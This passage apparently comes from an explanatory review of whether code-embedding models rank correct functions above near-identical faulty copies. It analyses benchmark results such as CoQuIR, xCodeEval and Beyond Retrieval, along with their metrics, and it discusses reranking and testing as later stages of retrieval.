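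Results with four faulty copies are harder to compare with chance. A random ordering of the five functions would put the correct one first 20% of the time. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large ranks it first for only 11% of queries, even though the correct function is in its first five results for 94%. A model need not prefer faulty code to score below 20%. Each faulty copy is the correct function plus an edit. Suppose each edit is independently as likely to raise the cosine with the query as to lower it. The correct function then comes first only if all four edits lower the cosine, which happens with probability $(1/2)^4$, or about 6%. Gemini Embedding 2's 33% is a better result against this 6% than against 20%.

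This is still a poor result for anyone who uses the first result returned. The correct function scores below at least one of its faulty copies in 67% of queries with Gemini Embedding 2 and 78% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For each of the four leading models, at least 91% of wrong first results are faulty copies of the correct function.

The type of error made little difference. Over all 23 embedding set-ups, a faulty copy scored at least as high as the correct function in 44% of comparisons, and the rate ranged from 39% to 48% across the six types of error. Kapoor and Khan also tested four of the smaller models on functions that combined up to four errors, and the rate was less than two percentage points lower than with a single error.

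Some of the faulty copies are arguably correct. One task asks for the smallest power of two at least as large as a given positive integer, and a faulty copy omits the opening check for numbers below 2. Judging by the code Kapoor and Khan print, this copy gives the right answer for every positive integer and fails only because a test calls it with 0. They acknowledge that tests may go beyond the inputs a description allows, but they don't say how often this happens. Only 9% of the faulty copies were made by removing a check, so such cases probably don't explain much of the overall result.

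### When the query is code

These results do not transfer directly to code-to-code search, because an English description shares little text with either a correct function or its faulty copies. A program used as a query may share nearly every token with a faulty copy of itself. If the query is the Python card program, the copy with `range(1,N)` differs from it by one character, while vykk's correct solution has quite different text.

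To see how this can affect a ranking, suppose each vector has three numbers, one for the task, one for the method and wording, and one for whether the program counts the first card. The code query is (2, 1, 0.1), and an English query for the same task is (2, 0, 0.1).

| Candidate | Vector | Cosine with the code query | Cosine with the English query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty copy of the code query | (2, 1, −0.1) | 0.996 | 0.890 |
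| Correct program, another method | (2, −1, 0.1) | 0.601 | 0.895 |
| Program for another task | (−2, 1, 0.1) | −0.597 | −0.890 |

The vectors reflect the error just enough for the English query to rank the correct program first. The code query ranks the faulty copy first by a wide margin, because the wording they share affects similarity more than the error does. Without the faulty copy in the pool, the same vectors would give a perfect score with either query.

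Code queries have the advantage that a program specifies its behaviour completely, while a description may leave out boundary cases. An embedding model can benefit only if its vectors preserve such details and give them enough weight.

Sun and colleagues provide some evidence about the weighting. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite short functions in C++, Java and Python without changing what they do, and kept a rewrite only if it passed 100 tests. They then measured how far each rewrite moved the vector:

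$$\mathrm{shift}(x, x') = (1 - \cos(f(x), f(x'))) \times 100$$

For all 14 models and every kind of rewrite, larger edits moved the vector further, although none of them changed the function's behaviour. A correct program that uses another method amounts to a very large edit of the query, and a faulty copy amounts to a tiny one. Adding edits of the same size that do change behaviour would show whether the vectors respond to behaviour at all, or only to the amount of text that changes.

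The effect of a faulty copy on the score also depends on the metric and the number of right answers. Suppose a faulty copy ranks first for every query and all the right answers follow immediately. Reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.5. With two right answers, AP falls from 1 to 0.58. But with 299 right answers, as in the CodeNet test of Venuta and colleagues, AP and P@50 would both still be 0.98. A tester who added one faulty copy per query to that pool and used either of those two metrics could easily conclude that the copies made no difference.

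*Beyond Retrieval* provides the most direct evidence from code queries. Two language models attempted 342 rewritten contest problems in five languages, and the benchmark includes all 3,414 programs, although only 1,065 passed every test. It counts failed attempts at the query's problem as wrong results. When the first ten results for a code-to-code query included both a correct and a failed program, a failed one ranked above the best correct one 43% of the time for Gemini Embedding 2 and 59% of the time for F2LLM-4B. The other models fell between these two.

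For comparison, if two correct and two failed programs were ranked at random, a failed one would come first half the time. The actual mix varies by query, so this baseline is rough, but it suggests that the models do little better than guessing. The failed programs are always in a different programming language from the query, so they are not near-copies of it. A same-language search that included faulty copies of the query would probably be harder.

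### Verdicts as labels

Contest archives contain many failed programs, and a tester can use the judge's verdict to label them. Khan, Bari and colleagues (2023) did this in *xCodeEval* for code-to-code retrieval across 17 languages. A candidate is relevant only if it passes the tests for the query's problem, which average about 50 per problem. They mention that candidates very similar to correct code make the task harder. But they fine-tuned their retrieval model and scored it by top-100 accuracy, so their results are weak evidence about zero-shot models or about whether correct programs outrank failed ones. Venuta and colleagues later used the same collection but discarded the incorrect submissions, so their test measured only whether a model finds programs for the same problem.

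Geng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CoQuIR*, measured the preference for correct code directly. For 348 CodeNet problems in up to ten languages, they took up to three accepted and three rejected submissions per language. The query is the problem description. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of accepted programs for a query, $\mathcal{N}$ the set of rejected ones and $s$ the similarity to the query, the pairwise preference accuracy is

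$$PPA = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|\,|\mathcal{N}|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbf{1}\left(s(p) > s(n)\right)$$

The measure is the share of pairs in which the accepted program scores higher, and guessing gives 50%. The 23 search models ranged from 34% to 60%, and most were below 50%. Voyage-code-3 was the best at finding programs for the right problem, with an NDCG@10 of 79, but it scored the accepted program higher in only 60% of pairs, the highest share of any model.

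Scores below 50% seem odd, since a model that can't distinguish correct code from incorrect code should score near 50%. One possible reason is that Geng and colleagues chose the accepted submissions that used the least processor time. Fast contest programs may be terse or full of low-level tricks, which could lead a model to rank them lower. Ties also count as failures, so any ties lower the score.

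A second part of CoQuIR uses 467 pairs of buggy and fixed Java code from real projects, which are closer to near-copies. Most models scored between 55% and 68%. These scores may overstate how well the models distinguish fixed code from buggy code, because a language model wrote each query by summarising the fixed version, so the query may share words with the fix. The keyword method BM25 scored 65%, more than all but four of the other models.

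Training can apparently make models better at ranking correct code above incorrect code. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on accepted and rejected submissions to other CodeNet problems, along with examples for efficiency, security and maintainability. They report gains of 20% to 30% in pairwise accuracy with little change in ordinary retrieval scores. As with POJ-Evl, the models may have learned what accepted programs from this source usually look like instead of how to find errors. Testing the trained models on single-edit copies would help distinguish these explanations.

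### How many programs fail in the MultiPL-E pool?

A test by Venuta and colleagues seems to contradict all this. A candidate had to pass its problem's unit tests to count as relevant, and the newer embedding models, from CodeRankEmbed to Qwen3-Embedding, scored between 93 and 100 in Java, C#, C++ and JavaScript. The programs were written by the language model StarCoder2 as solutions to problems from MultiPL-E, which translates the HumanEval problems into other languages.

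Venuta and colleagues say the test measures whether a model can tell correct implementations from incorrect ones. Whether it does depends on how many incorrect implementations each query's problem has, which they do not report. Each problem has at most 50 solutions, and a query has 42.7 correct answers on average, so there can be at most about seven failing programs per query on average.

If a model recognises the problem perfectly and ignores correctness, its expected precision with $F$ failing programs is roughly

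$$\frac{42.7}{42.7 + F}$$

This is 86% for seven failing programs, 96% for two and 100% for none. A model may therefore score 93 or more with little or no ability to detect errors. If the number of failing programs is close to seven, the best models must be doing more than recognising the problem, though even then they could just be favouring the most typical solution. StarCoder2's correct answers to an easy problem may well resemble each other more than they resemble its mistakes.

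The selection of queries makes the test even easier. Venuta and colleagues dropped a problem in a given language if it had fewer than 20 correct solutions in that language. This left 258 of the 656 possible queries (164 problems in four languages). The dropped problems are the ones StarCoder2 usually got wrong, where a model would have had the most failing programs to reject. Venuta and colleagues say that this dataset has a severe ceiling effect. Counting the failing programs for each remaining query would show how much of the score reflects correctness. This would take very little work because they already have the test results.

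### Leaving correctness to a later stage

Some engineers would reply that none of this matters much, because an embedding model only has to supply a shortlist. A slower model can then compare the query with each candidate, and developers can run tests to find which ones work. Kapoor and Khan accept this approach, and their results support it, since Gemini Embedding 2 returns the correct function among its first five results for 99.7% of queries. The order of those results matters little to a developer who is going to run all five anyway.

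That result depends on each function having at most four faulty copies, because a model that ranks all versions of a function above other code will then always have the correct one in its first five results. With 49 faulty copies and a random order among the 50 versions, the correct one would be in the first ten only 20% of the time. An archive can easily have that many, as CodeNet averages about 1,600 rejected submissions per problem, and the first ten results of an unfiltered search could all be rejected ones.

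The later stages of retrieval aren't reliable by default either. *Beyond Retrieval* tried four existing rerankers, models that read the query and a candidate together, on the top 128 results of a strong embedding model. In code-to-code search, only Qwen3-Reranker-4B improved NDCG@10, by 3.3%, and the other three lowered it. A reranker trained partly on failed solutions improved results on all three of the benchmark's search tasks, so the approach can work.

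Testing is more dependable where it is possible. Geng and colleagues point out that it often takes a lot of effort, because someone has to work out the correct output and because some tests fail at random. Code-to-code search partly avoids the need to work out the correct output. If the query is a working program, an engineer can run it and each candidate on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This is easy for contest programs but much harder for a method that needs a database, a network connection or the rest of its project.

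Some uses have no later stage. A tool that looks for duplicated functions in a large codebase may compare millions of pairs and can't test them all, and a coding assistant may copy from the first result. Kapoor and Khan acknowledge that it is unknown how often these searches would return a near-copy with different behaviour. They cite a 2009 study in which developers had changed the copies inconsistently in 52% of groups of duplicated code. Not all those changes were errors, but the finding suggests that near-copies are common in real projects, where an old version of a function can remain in one file after someone has fixed it in another.
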